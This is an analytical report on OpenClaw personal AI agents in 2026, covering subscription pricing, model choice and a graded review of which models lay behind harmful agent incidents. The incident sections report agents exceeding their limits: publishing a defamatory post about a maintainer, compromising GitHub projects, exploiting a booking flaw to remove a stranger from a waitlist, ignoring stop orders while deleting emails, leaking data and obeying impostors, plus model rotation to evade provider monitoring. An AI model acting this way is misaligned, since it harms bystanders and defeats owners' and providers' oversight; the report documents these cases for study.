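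The cheapest model in the table, Haiku 5.5, is closed, so an owner who only wants a low bill no longer needs an open-weight model. However, Haiku 5.5 is a small model, and its price rises fivefold for prompts over 100,000 tokens, which a heartbeat with a long history can easily exceed. Open-weight models are also not always cheap. The input alone would cost $90 on Step 5 Preview, the model OpenClaw users ran most in November.

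Real bills can be much higher than these. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an analyst who used OpenClaw for coding, document review and summaries put the metered cost at $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 a month.

### Why the subscription was such a bargain

In January 2026 the FAQ for Clawdbot, as OpenClaw was then called, marked the subscription login "Recommended!" and warned that an API key "can get expensive fast". Opus cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens that spring, so a run the size of the example cost 34 cents without caching. At that price, a $200-a-month Claude Max plan paid for itself at about 20 runs a day, and further runs cost nothing extra until the owner reached the plan's usage limits.

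VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) reports that some subscribers paying $20 to $200 a month used tokens worth hundreds or even thousands of dollars more than they paid, at list prices. Anthropic's own costs were presumably lower. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that outside tools were "really hard for us to do sustainably" because they bypassed the caching that makes Anthropic's own tools cheaper to serve. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Caching more than halves the cost of Opus in the example, but even with perfect caching, a busy agent would use far more than a person typing questions.

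### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic began blocking some outside tools that used subscription logins in January 2026, and the general cut-off followed on 4 April. InfoWorld's *Anthropic cuts OpenClaw access from Claude subscriptions, offers credits to ease transition* (2026) quotes the email in which Anthropic told subscribers that harnesses like OpenClaw "will draw from extra usage instead of from your subscription". Owners could still use Claude but had to pay for it separately. The Next Web (2026) put the increase at up to 50 times what some users had been paying. To soften the change, Anthropic (2026) offered subscribers a one-time credit that they could also spend in third-party products.

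OpenClaw might have been able to get around the cut-off by passing its requests through Claude Code's own command-line program, and Cherny said publicly that this kind of use was allowed. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, wrote on Hacker News that he had built support for this route and switched off heartbeats on it to save tokens, but Anthropic still blocked parts of OpenClaw's system prompt. Neas reports in *Anthropic Broke My OpenClaw Stack. GPT 5.4 Put It Back Together* that Cherny had called an earlier block "likely an overactive abuse classifier".

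In May Anthropic announced that from 15 June subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for agents, worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan, with usage charged at API prices. At 34 cents a run, the $20 credit would have lasted the example agent a little over a day. Anthropic paused the change on the day it was due to start. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) says that third-party apps "still draw from your subscription limits". So the flat-price arrangement that many people think ended for good in April was back by June, at least officially.

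The rules since then are hard to reconcile. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* says subscription logins are for Claude Code and Anthropic's other apps. It forbids outside developers from routing requests through their users' plans, and Anthropic reserves the right to enforce this without notice. But it also allows subscribers to sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, which is the program OpenClaw calls. An owner who connects OpenClaw this way is probably within the rules, but would be unwise to depend on that route.

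Since 7 October, some plans have also included monthly API credits, worth $100 on Max and $200 on Ultra, according to Anthropic's list of plans. The owner uses the credits through an API key, so they should work in OpenClaw. Anthropic makes an exception for apps that charge for Claude use through "linked billing". The Ultra credit would cover the example month on Opus 5.5 if caching worked well.

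### What OpenAI and Google did

OpenAI took the opposite approach. In March, OpenClaw's *OpenAI* page claimed that the company "explicitly supports" subscription logins in tools like OpenClaw. The quoted words are OpenClaw's, and its creator, Steinberger, had joined OpenAI a month earlier. Users who replied to Steinberger in April knew of approving posts by OpenAI employees but no formal policy. In practice the login worked, and OpenClaw's blog presents it as the normal way to use OpenAI's models, on the grounds that "you should not have to pay twice for the same model".

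OpenAI also tried to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers. When Anthropic announced its credit plan in May, Sam Altman offered new business customers two free months of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). The offer was for businesses, so it would have done little for a hobbyist with one agent.

Google's subscribers reported harsher treatment. In *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users of its coding tool Antigravity complained that Google had banned paying customers without warning, and asked for temporary rate limits instead. One person reported being banned for using a different harness, OpenCode, without ever having tried OpenClaw. These accounts come only from users and don't show how many people Google banned.

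### Where Claude's users went

The best evidence of users switching is for a move from Claude subscriptions to paying for Claude by the token. In the 30 days to 6 May, almost exactly the first month after the cut-off, OpenClaw users spent an estimated $3.5 million through OpenRouter on Opus 4.6 alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had also climbed from fifth place among OpenClaw's models in early March to third, though the two rankings may cover periods of different lengths. This is what one would expect if some subscribers had started paying by the token.

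The later shift to cheap Chinese models is much larger and well documented, but harder to connect to the cut-off. Claude was still near the top a month after the cut-off and dropped out of the top ten only later. By then Anthropic had let third-party apps draw on subscriptions again, which gave Claude users a reason to leave OpenRouter without changing models. The shift could also have come from new owners who had never used Claude.

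The evidence that users are moving to OpenAI's plans is only anecdotal, because subscription traffic doesn't appear in OpenRouter's data. Axios found users replying to an Anthropic product manager that they were switching to Codex, though people who say this in anger don't always leave. VentureBeat quotes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer, as being "increasingly bullish about OpenAI".

Neas rebuilt his agent with GPT-5.4 in place of Claude for planning and conversation, and Gemini 3 Pro for reading long documents. He kept Claude Opus only in Anthropic's own tools. He says he chose GPT-5.4 because it was stable, good at coordinating work and available on terms he could rely on. GPT-5.4 is also a closed model, so not everyone who gave up Claude in April switched to open weights.

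### Free previews

Because switching models is easy, a free offer can move a lot of traffic quickly. Kimi K2.5 led OpenClaw's ranking in February, when users were offered free access to it, but had fallen to fifteenth by early May. Trinity Large reached third in March as a free preview but wasn't in the top ten by November. Newer models came out in the meantime, so the end of a free offer may not be the only reason for these falls.

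Step 5 Preview rose even faster, reaching nearly half of OpenClaw's tokens about two months after its release. It is unclear whether the model was on promotion. At its list price of $1 per million, a month of OpenClaw's input would have cost about $6 million, well above the estimate for Opus 4.6 in May. People who otherwise pick models at a third of the list price probably didn't pay that much, which suggests a discount, free credits or a lot of cached input. In any of these cases, the model's high share wouldn't show that owners thought it was the best for the job.

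### Two models in one agent

OpenClaw lets owners set a separate model for the heartbeat, and many would see little point in paying Opus prices to check whether anything has happened. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* similarly recommends a larger model for hard or ambiguous problems and a smaller one for routine work.

Suppose the example agent sends 40 of its 50 daily runs to MiniMax M2.7 and the other ten to Opus 5.5. Without caching, the month costs $24 for MiniMax and $81 for Opus, a total of $105 instead of the $405 it would cost to use Opus for every run. The open-weight model then processes 80% of the tokens, but 77% of the money goes to the closed one. OpenRouter's figures for OpenClaw in May showed a similar split between tokens and spending. A single group of owners who route their work this way could produce that split, so it doesn't necessarily mean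 that thrifty owners use open models and richer ones use Claude.

Routing tasks to cheaper models saves money, but the risks are easy to overlook. OpenClaw's suggested low-cost models for heartbeats include a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and its sample heartbeat checklist includes checking the owner's inboxes for urgent messages. An owner who followed both suggestions would have a tiny model reading email from strangers, which OpenClaw's own security guide warns against.

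If the heartbeat shares the main conversation, the small model can also stay in use afterward and receive the next ordinary request. Owners usually discover this when the conversation is too long for the small model and the run fails. If the conversation is short enough to fit, the owner might not notice that a much weaker model is now using the main agent's tools.

### Privacy, bans, hardware and reliability

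Privacy is a good reason to run a model at home, but not to use an open-weight model on another company's server, because that company still receives the user's email. Neas runs an open-weight Qwen model on his own machine to search his agent's notes, because it is cheap and private and doesn't depend on a supplier's prices. The agent's main conversation still goes to OpenAI, so his privacy is only partial, as it is for anyone who divides tasks between a local model and a remote one.

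Fear of losing an account is better documented. One user replying to Steinberger said Anthropic had emailed him threatening a ban unless he changed how he paid, although another user had never heard of this happening. Someone else was relieved that capable open-weight models existed to limit suppliers' bad behaviour. In complaints on Google's forum, users mention bans on people's main work accounts, in which case an owner would lose far more than an agent. Running downloaded weights removes this risk, and using a hosted open-weight model reduces it because the owner can move to another host and keep the same model.

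There is little evidence that ordinary owners choose open models to avoid refusals. The users who complained about Claude in April and May wrote about prices, unclear rules and bans. Few people need an uncensored model for everyday tasks such as rescheduling an appointment. Avoiding refusals did matter for Truth Terminal, whose appeal depended on posts that would have been hard to get from a commercial model.

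The hardware needed to run a model locally is a reason to choose a hosted one. According to Clawdbot's FAQ, the harness could run on a Raspberry Pi or a server with 1 GB of memory because the heavy computation happened at the model provider. A local model needs a powerful graphics card. Even with free electricity, a $1,500 card takes about 50 months to pay for itself compared with hosted MiniMax M2.7 at $30 a month. It takes less than four months compared with Opus at $405 a month, but a model that fits on one card isn't a substitute for Opus.

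Closed models were also more reliable, at least early in the year. The same FAQ warned that most local models couldn't read images and didn't separate their reasoning from their answers. One user in the April discussion exaggerated in calling OpenClaw "almost useless without claude models", since many owners were already using Kimi and MiniMax. Closed models could fail too, as Gemini Flash sometimes did with an error when its reasoning mode was on.

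### What a careless owner notices

Metered billing gives people a reason to check what their agents are doing. The owner who cut token use by nearly 90% started reading the logs because the cost kept rising. With a flat subscription or a free model, that waste and other behaviour visible in the logs could have gone unnoticed for months.

Careless owners are therefore probably more common on flat-price and free plans than among people who pay Opus prices by the token, though no survey has tested this. Even if that is right, they wouldn't all be using open-weight models. In January the convenient flat plan came with Claude Opus. Later in the year it might have been a ChatGPT subscription, a Claude plan again or one of the flat-rate plans that the Chinese company Z.ai sells for its GLM models. An owner who never opens the settings uses whichever model came with the account, and the agent's heartbeats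 resend the whole conversation.

Careful owners choose both closed and open models. Someone worried about prompt injection has reason to pay for a closed model such as Opus, while someone worried about confidential files may run a weaker open model at home and restrict its tools. People who plan to send spam or commit fraud have the strongest reason to insist on downloaded weights, because they expect to be banned. They too may supervise their agents closely.

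## Which models were behind the agents that caused harm?

Most reports of personal agents causing harm don't name the model. Reports identify the model in two of the seven incidents from early 2026 described here, and both times it is a version of Claude Opus, Anthropic's closed flagship model. Four agents running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 also failed badly, but in an experiment where researchers were trying to break them. Outsiders can't check any of these attributions against logs that show the model.

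### How good the evidence can be

An attribution can have one of five grades:

- Confirmed by logs: records from the harness or the model's provider show which model produced the harmful action.
- Stated by the operator: the person who set up the agent names the model.
- Claimed by the agent: the agent's posts or profile name it.
- Inferred: someone has worked it out from dates or default settings, as with the version of Llama behind Truth Terminal.
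- Unknown: nobody has named a model, or the accounts give no basis for choosing between several.

An agent's operator can read the model's name in the configuration file but may have reasons to lie about it. The name given in an agent's output or profile is even less reliable, because a language model can't reliably identify itself unless the harness puts its name in the prompt, and the operator can write anything in the profile.

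The logs on the owner's disk should often be enough for the top grade, but an owner whose agent has harmed a stranger has little reason to publish them.

### MJ Rathbun

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a request to add a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words in which it accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". It later posted an apology.

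Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's working hours from GitHub's activity data. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that a program was running unattended, but it doesn't help identify the model.

The operator came forward anonymously about a week after the attack. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints the post in which Shambaugh quotes the operator's statement. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, as a kind of "social experiment". It scheduled its own reminders to look for projects, submit code and answer comments. The operator sent messages of five to ten words and usually replied "you respond, dont ask me" when the agent reported a comment. The operator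 denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six more days.

This deployment was incautious by the definition used here, although the operator took some precautions. The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine, which protected the operator's private data but did not protect Shambaugh. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that roughly a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent.

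The operator also said that the agent switched between several models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator did not name the models or providers in the statement. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, notes on its OpenClaw page that the underlying model was not identified.

Switching between models makes it harder to identify which one was responsible, even for someone with access to the operator. One model may have researched Shambaugh, another drafted the post and a third published it. Only the log for those hours would show which model did what. Shambaugh compared writing styles and found that the operator made spelling mistakes and used curly apostrophes where the agent used straight ones. This comparison helps to distinguish a person's writing from a machine's, but it doesn't show which model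 wrote the text.

Commenters on Shambaugh's blog said people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a string of text that makes Claude refuse to continue. An agent running on Claude might have stopped when it read those pages, but with several models in rotation, a stop would show only which model was in use at that moment.

### What each provider could see

A model provider can look for misuse only in the requests it receives. Requests to look up a programmer's public work or publish a blog post are unremarkable on their own. If the attack took five calls and the agent sent each to one of three providers at random, the chance that a single provider received all five would be 3 × (1/3)^5, or about 1.2%.

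Rotating models may have hidden less from providers than this. The harness resends the conversation with every call, so a provider that received only the last call could also have received the text of the first four. But an agent that works mostly through scheduled jobs can start many of them with an empty history. The operator also didn't say how often the models changed. If they changed once a day, one provider may well have handled the whole attack.

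Rotating between models also weakens a provider's main sanction, which is closing the operator's account. If one company had done that, the agent could have carried on with the other companies' models. GitHub was better placed to stop the agent than any model provider, because the agent submitted code, commented and published its blog there. Shambaugh worries most about open models running on people's own computers, where no provider sees the requests.

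Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. If the operator directed the attack, they were supervising the agent and used it for harassment, which is a different problem from carelessness.

The operator also published the agent's personality file, which described it as a "scientific programming God!" and instructed it not to back down when it was right. Shambaugh found no sign of jailbreaking in it. If the file is genuine, the attack didn't depend on elaborate tricks to bypass a model's restrictions. Nothing in the file suggests that the agent ran on an uncensored open-weight model.

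### hackerbot-claw

Between 21 and 28 February, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked seven open-source projects, including some from Microsoft and the monitoring company DataDog. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* reports that the account ran its own code on the systems of five. The worst damage was to Trivy, a security tool, where the attacker stole a credential, made its repository private and deleted 178 releases. GitHub later removed the account.

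The account's profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5". The model name is in the form that software uses to call the model, so the owner may have copied it from a real configuration, but anyone who had read Anthropic's documentation could have typed it. Someone attacking other people's projects is also an unreliable source, and might name a famous model for attention. Anthropic could check the claim against its records if it identified the account, but InfoQ reports no statement from the company.

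The harness is also uncertain. The name "claw" suggests OpenClaw or a related harness, but nothing in the profile confirms this. No one knows whether a hobbyist ran the agent or how much of its activity that person directed. If the profile was accurate, the attacker relied on a model whose developer could cut off access at any time, which is surprising for someone with good reason to expect a ban.

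In one project, the attacker tried to mislead an AI code reviewer that was also running on Claude (Sonnet 4.6), and the reviewer flagged the attempt immediately.

### The gym booking

The AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* dates the next case to 30 April. Bird, an Australian software developer, asked his OpenClaw agent to book a gym class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent found a flaw that let it book months further ahead than the gym normally allowed. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the agent whether it could move him up. The agent removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Bird to third.

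He asked the agent to reverse the change, and it reported that it couldn't. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* adds that neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software had responded to requests for comment.

The model is better documented in this case than in most. Willison (2026) attributes a quotation from the agent to "OpenClaw (running Opus 4.6)", and the AI Incident Database also names Opus 4.6. Neither gives a source for the model name. Bird is the most likely source, so the grade is probably "stated by the operator".

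The evidence that the event happened is weaker than the coverage suggests. ABC News first reported it on 10 August, more than three months after the event. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), issued a notice the next day, but it relied on ABC's report. Bird has since deleted his blog post about the episode and declined a BBC interview.

The security company Aikido tested whether the story was plausible by building an imitation booking site with the same two weaknesses and connecting it to OpenClaw running Opus 4.6, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026). The agent bypassed the booking limit in nine of ten conversations, five times after the user's first message. In two conversations, it cancelled another user's reservation. The researchers never told it to exploit a flaw.

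So the model could do what Bird described and sometimes did it unprompted, but this doesn't confirm that it did so in April. With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of cancelling someone else's booking is wide, from about 3% to 56%. Aikido's researchers thought the model would have refused more often with extended reasoning, which they didn't use. They tested only Opus 4.6, so the result can't show whether a weaker model would have caused more or less trouble.

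### Summer Yue's inbox

In February, an OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness had to summarise the conversation to fit the model's context limit, and the summary left out her instruction.

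A screenshot that Willison describes shows Yue telling the agent to stop three times within about three minutes while it kept running deletion commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini it was running on. Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, while the AI Incident Database (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them.

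The posts by Yue that Willison quotes don't name the model. Which model it was might matter less than usual, because the harness had already dropped the instruction. The agent's failure to stop is harder to explain that way, but it's unclear whether her messages reached the model while it was working.

Yue had told the agent to get her approval before every deletion, and she was watching when things went wrong. But she gave that instruction in the conversation, where the harness could lose it. A setting that made the harness hold each deletion for her approval would have remained in force after it summarized the conversation.

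### Other reports that name no model

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, first used OpenClaw to send himself a daily news digest. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that after Boyd gave OpenClaw access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and wrote to random contacts. Boyd blamed the software, which he called "half-baked".

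In another case, agents created dating profiles for their owners and chatted with matches, sometimes without the owners' knowledge. At least one profile used a real person's photographs without permission, according to the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026).

Owners have also suffered harm from extensions, which OpenClaw calls skills. The AI Incident Database's *OpenClaw users* summarises research by the security company Bitdefender, which judged about 17% of a February sample of skills to be malicious. Some of the malicious skills looked for private keys and other credentials and sent them to the attacker. A better model might refuse to install a suspicious skill, but once the malicious code is running, it can steal a key whichever model the agent uses.

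Of these incidents, the thefts come closest to an agent losing its owner's money, but the database's summary gives no figure for losses. The table below is therefore a poor guide to financial harm.

### Agents of Chaos

The best information about models comes from an experiment described in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with OpenClaw agents, often trying to make them fail. Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, and two others (Doug and Mira) ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

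Each agent had its own virtual machine with 20 GB of storage and could use the chat service Discord and its own email account. The agents had no restrictions on tools, could run any shell command, and could rewrite their own instructions. Some also had administrator rights. These permissions resemble those of a careless deployment, but people started most of the agents' actions and often watched the results.

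The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. The table lists the main failures by model.

| What happened | Agent | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret, while the email remained on the server | Ash | Kimi K2.5 |
| Ran commands and transferred files for people other than the owner | Doug and Mira | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine | Ash | Kimi K2.5 |
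| Disclosed a Social Security number and bank details from the mailbox | Jarvis | Kimi K2.5 |
| Continued a pointless conversation for at least nine days | Ash and Flux | Kimi K2.5 |
| Let a non-owner fill up storage until the email server failed, without warning the owner | Doug and Mira | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Broke off answers on politically sensitive subjects | Quinn | Kimi K2.5 |
| Deleted records and stopped serving other users after a researcher made it apologise | Ash | Kimi K2.5 |
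| Accepted an impostor as its owner and erased its memory files | Ash | Kimi K2.5 |
| Followed rules that an outsider had altered, and removed people from the server | Ash | Kimi K2.5 |
| Emailed a false accusation about a named person to its contacts | Ash | Kimi K2.5 |

Kimi agents were responsible for nine of these eleven failures, but this is weak evidence that Kimi was the less safe model. Four of the six agents ran on Kimi, so an even spread would have given them about seven failures. Ash alone accounts for seven of the eleven, apparently because researchers kept returning to it. The researchers didn't repeat each attack on both models and state that they weren't trying to estimate failure rates. Their persistence also affected the results, since several of them failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded.

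Both models also resisted some requests. Ash recognised an impostor who had changed his display name in a channel where it had already dealt with him. Doug refused a stranger's request to arrange a meeting with its owner, but revealed the owner's private email address in the process. In another test, one of the two Claude agents flagged a researcher's request to the other as manipulation, and they agreed on a safety policy.

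Quinn's failure is the only one that clearly depended on the supplier. When Quinn searched for news about the jailed Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, the service run by Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, cut off the answer with an unexplained error. An owner could try the same weights on another company's servers, but any avoidance the model learned in training would remain.

Some failures were less serious than they sound. The nine-day conversation used about 60,000 tokens, which would have cost at most $1.50 at Claude Opus 4.6's output price. The agents also rarely acted on their own initiative, even when told to. Scheduled jobs often failed to start, and Shapira and colleagues had to install much of the software by hand.

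### The incidents together

| Case | Date (2026) | Harm | Model | Open or closed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Boyd's OpenClaw agent | Late January | Over 500 unwanted messages | Not named | Unknown | Unknown |
| Malicious OpenClaw skills | February | Stolen credentials | Not named | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenClaw dating profiles | February | Fake profile, misuse of photographs | Not named | Unknown | Unknown |
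| MJ Rathbun (OpenClaw) | 11 February | Public attack on a person | Several, not named | Unknown | Rotation stated by the operator; models unknown |
| hackerbot-claw (harness unknown) | 21–28 February | Five projects compromised | Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | Claimed by the agent |
| Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent | 23 February (reported) | Emails deleted | Not named | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gym booking (OpenClaw) | 30 April | Stranger removed from a waiting list | Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | Probably stated by the operator |
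| Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn (experiment) | February | Data disclosed, files erased, false accusation | Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | Stated by the operators |
| Doug and Mira (experiment) | February | Unauthorised commands, email server failure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | Stated by the operators |

Shapira and colleagues published the agents' Discord conversations, so outsiders can verify much of what happened. They must still rely on the researchers' description of the setup to know which models the agents used, but the researchers had no obvious reason to misreport this.

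The table excludes AI laboratories' own test agents, although Axios presents the gym case alongside a "far more ominous run" of disclosures about them. Laboratories normally test their own models, so these cases would add closed models to the table without showing what hobbyists choose. The conditions also differ. TechRepublic mentions August tests in which British researchers gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents deliberately permissive conditions, and the agents took actions nobody had authorized. The table includes Shapira and colleagues' agents because they ran hobbyists' software on models anyone could use, and some of the agents' emails and posts reached people outside the test.

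### Why Claude may be overrepresented

Claude Opus is the only model named in the incidents outside the experiment, but two cases are far too few to establish a pattern. If half of all such incidents involved open-weight models, and reports named the model in a random selection of them, two named cases would both involve closed models a quarter of the time. In one of the two cases, the only evidence of the model is a line in the attacker's profile.

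Reports are probably also more likely to name some models than others. Readers have heard of Claude, so a journalist has more reason to mention it than MiniMax or GLM. An owner who pays for the best model may also be more likely to name it.

Stronger models are also more likely to complete a harmful action that takes many steps, because errors add up over a long task, as they did in AutoGPT's loop. With equal numbers of attempts at a ten-step action, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time would cause about 2.6 times as many incidents as one that gets each step right 90% of the time. This argument rests only on arithmetic, and it applies best to cases like the gym booking, where the agent had to find a flaw and use it. Sending 500 messages or deleting an inbox takes much less skill, and a weaker model may be more likely to do either by mistake.

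These reports also come mostly from English-language sources. OpenClaw has many users in China, who probably run mostly Chinese models. If their agents deleted emails or spammed relatives, these reports probably wouldn't include it. Several of the people involved were unusually well placed to explain what had happened. Yue works on AI safety, Bird works in the AI industry, and Shambaugh already knew about OpenClaw when an OpenClaw agent attacked him. Someone with less experience might never realise that an agent was responsible.

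The incidents also all happened between January and April, although the gym case became public in August. They happened before Claude models dropped out of OpenClaw's top ten on OpenRouter, so the table can't show which models were causing harm by the autumn.

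## How much weaker are the open models these agents use?

In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly three to eight months, depending on the test. OpenClaw agents often used smaller open-weight models, which were probably further behind. But even a free open-weight model was far more capable than the GPT-4 that AutoGPT's users had waited to access in 2023.

### How big the lag is

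Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its capability index and counted back to the last date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. Epoch had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

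The "not significantly better" standard is generous to open-weight models. Epoch recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If catching up required the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

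Epoch warns that the true gap may be larger, partly because closed labs don't always release their best models. That part of the gap matters less for hobbyists, who can't use unreleased models anyway.

The lag also depends on the test. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and it was probably the strongest open-weight model at the time, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain's AISI tested the model on cyber tasks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared its score on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis.

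| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 4.1 (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber tasks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All subjects combined (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

AISI's short tasks each test a specific skill, while the long ones require a complete attack on a simulated network. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI doesn't know whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan. The second weakness would matter more for personal agents, which also have to carry out many steps in a row. AISI has few simulated networks, so it treats this comparison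 as weaker evidence than the short tasks.

Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are, since developers can tune a model to them. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, they scored 42% and 61%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but it did significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

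A LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use outside hosting companies that may serve a degraded version of the model. Many OpenClaw owners also get open-weight models from such hosts, so these tests may be fairly accurate for their agents.

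### Is the gap closing?

Estimates from the autumn range from about three to seven months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives that lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test about furniture assembly. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

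The gap on the Intelligence Index appears to have doubled from 9 points to 18, but Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index between the two measurements. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Claude Fable 5, the closed leader, scored 60. More recently, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. According to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, the new version stops laboratories from training on most of the test. Open-weight models could therefore have lost points without getting any worse.

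Tom's Hardware also reports a forecast that the lag could grow to nine months, as Chinese laboratories lose access to advanced chips and American laboratories make it harder to train on their models' output. Raschka's figure of 93 days suggests that the lag is shrinking instead.

### The models people actually run

These figures mostly describe the best open-weight models, which few agents use. On OpenClaw's OpenRouter page for November, GLM 5.3 accounts for only 2% of the tokens. Its smaller version, GLM 5.3 Flash, accounts for three times as many, and six of the ten most used models are Flash versions from various companies.

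A Flash version is faster and cheaper because the model is smaller. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Flash with about a quarter of the computation it used for V4 Pro. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives the lag for V4 Pro in April, so V4 Flash was presumably further behind. The DeepSeek versions popular in November are newer and probably better. None of the lag estimates above covers Step 5 Preview, which processed nearly half of OpenClaw's tokens.

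Epoch's index includes some models that OpenClaw agents used earlier in the year. The last column of the table gives the age of the older closed model on the date of the ranking.

| Model | Place in OpenClaw's ranking, 2026 | Score | Older closed model that scored higher | Its age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | First, 12 February | 148.2 | GPT-5 (150.0) | 6 months |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | In the top 20 as a free model, 6 May | 140.8 | o1 (142.8) | Over 16 months |
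| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | Third, 6 May | 152.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | Nearly 6 months |

Differences of one or two points are within the margin of error, so these ages are rough. Epoch's more generous standard would shorten them. Still, a single figure for "the open-weight lag" hides a clear difference between the two open-weight models. Kimi K2.5 was new and close to the best available, while gpt-oss-120b was older and free for owners to use.

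In August 2025, Epoch estimated a lag of a year or less for models that fit on a consumer graphics card. Like the other estimates, this one describes the best model in its category.

### Closed models can be old or small too

An owner who pays for a closed model doesn't necessarily get the newest one. The agent in the gym-booking case ran Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. Anthropic had already replaced it with Opus 4.7 by 30 April, the reported date of the incident, and Opus 4.8 was out by the time the press covered the case in August.

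The owner had lost very little by not upgrading to Opus 4.7, which was two weeks old at the time and scored less than one point higher on Epoch's index. His delay was much shorter than the open-weight lag.

Owners who never change their settings fall further behind. Suppose someone followed OpenClaw's advice in January, chose Opus 4.5, and never switched. That model scores 149.9, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in late April, scores 151.6. The difference is again within the margin of error, but by then Opus 4.5 had no clear advantage over the best open-weight models.

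Small closed models are weaker still. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 143.1 and the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 140.4, both well below Kimi K2.5. An owner who switched from Haiku to the open-weight Kimi in February would have got a stronger agent.

### What a lag means for the length of a task

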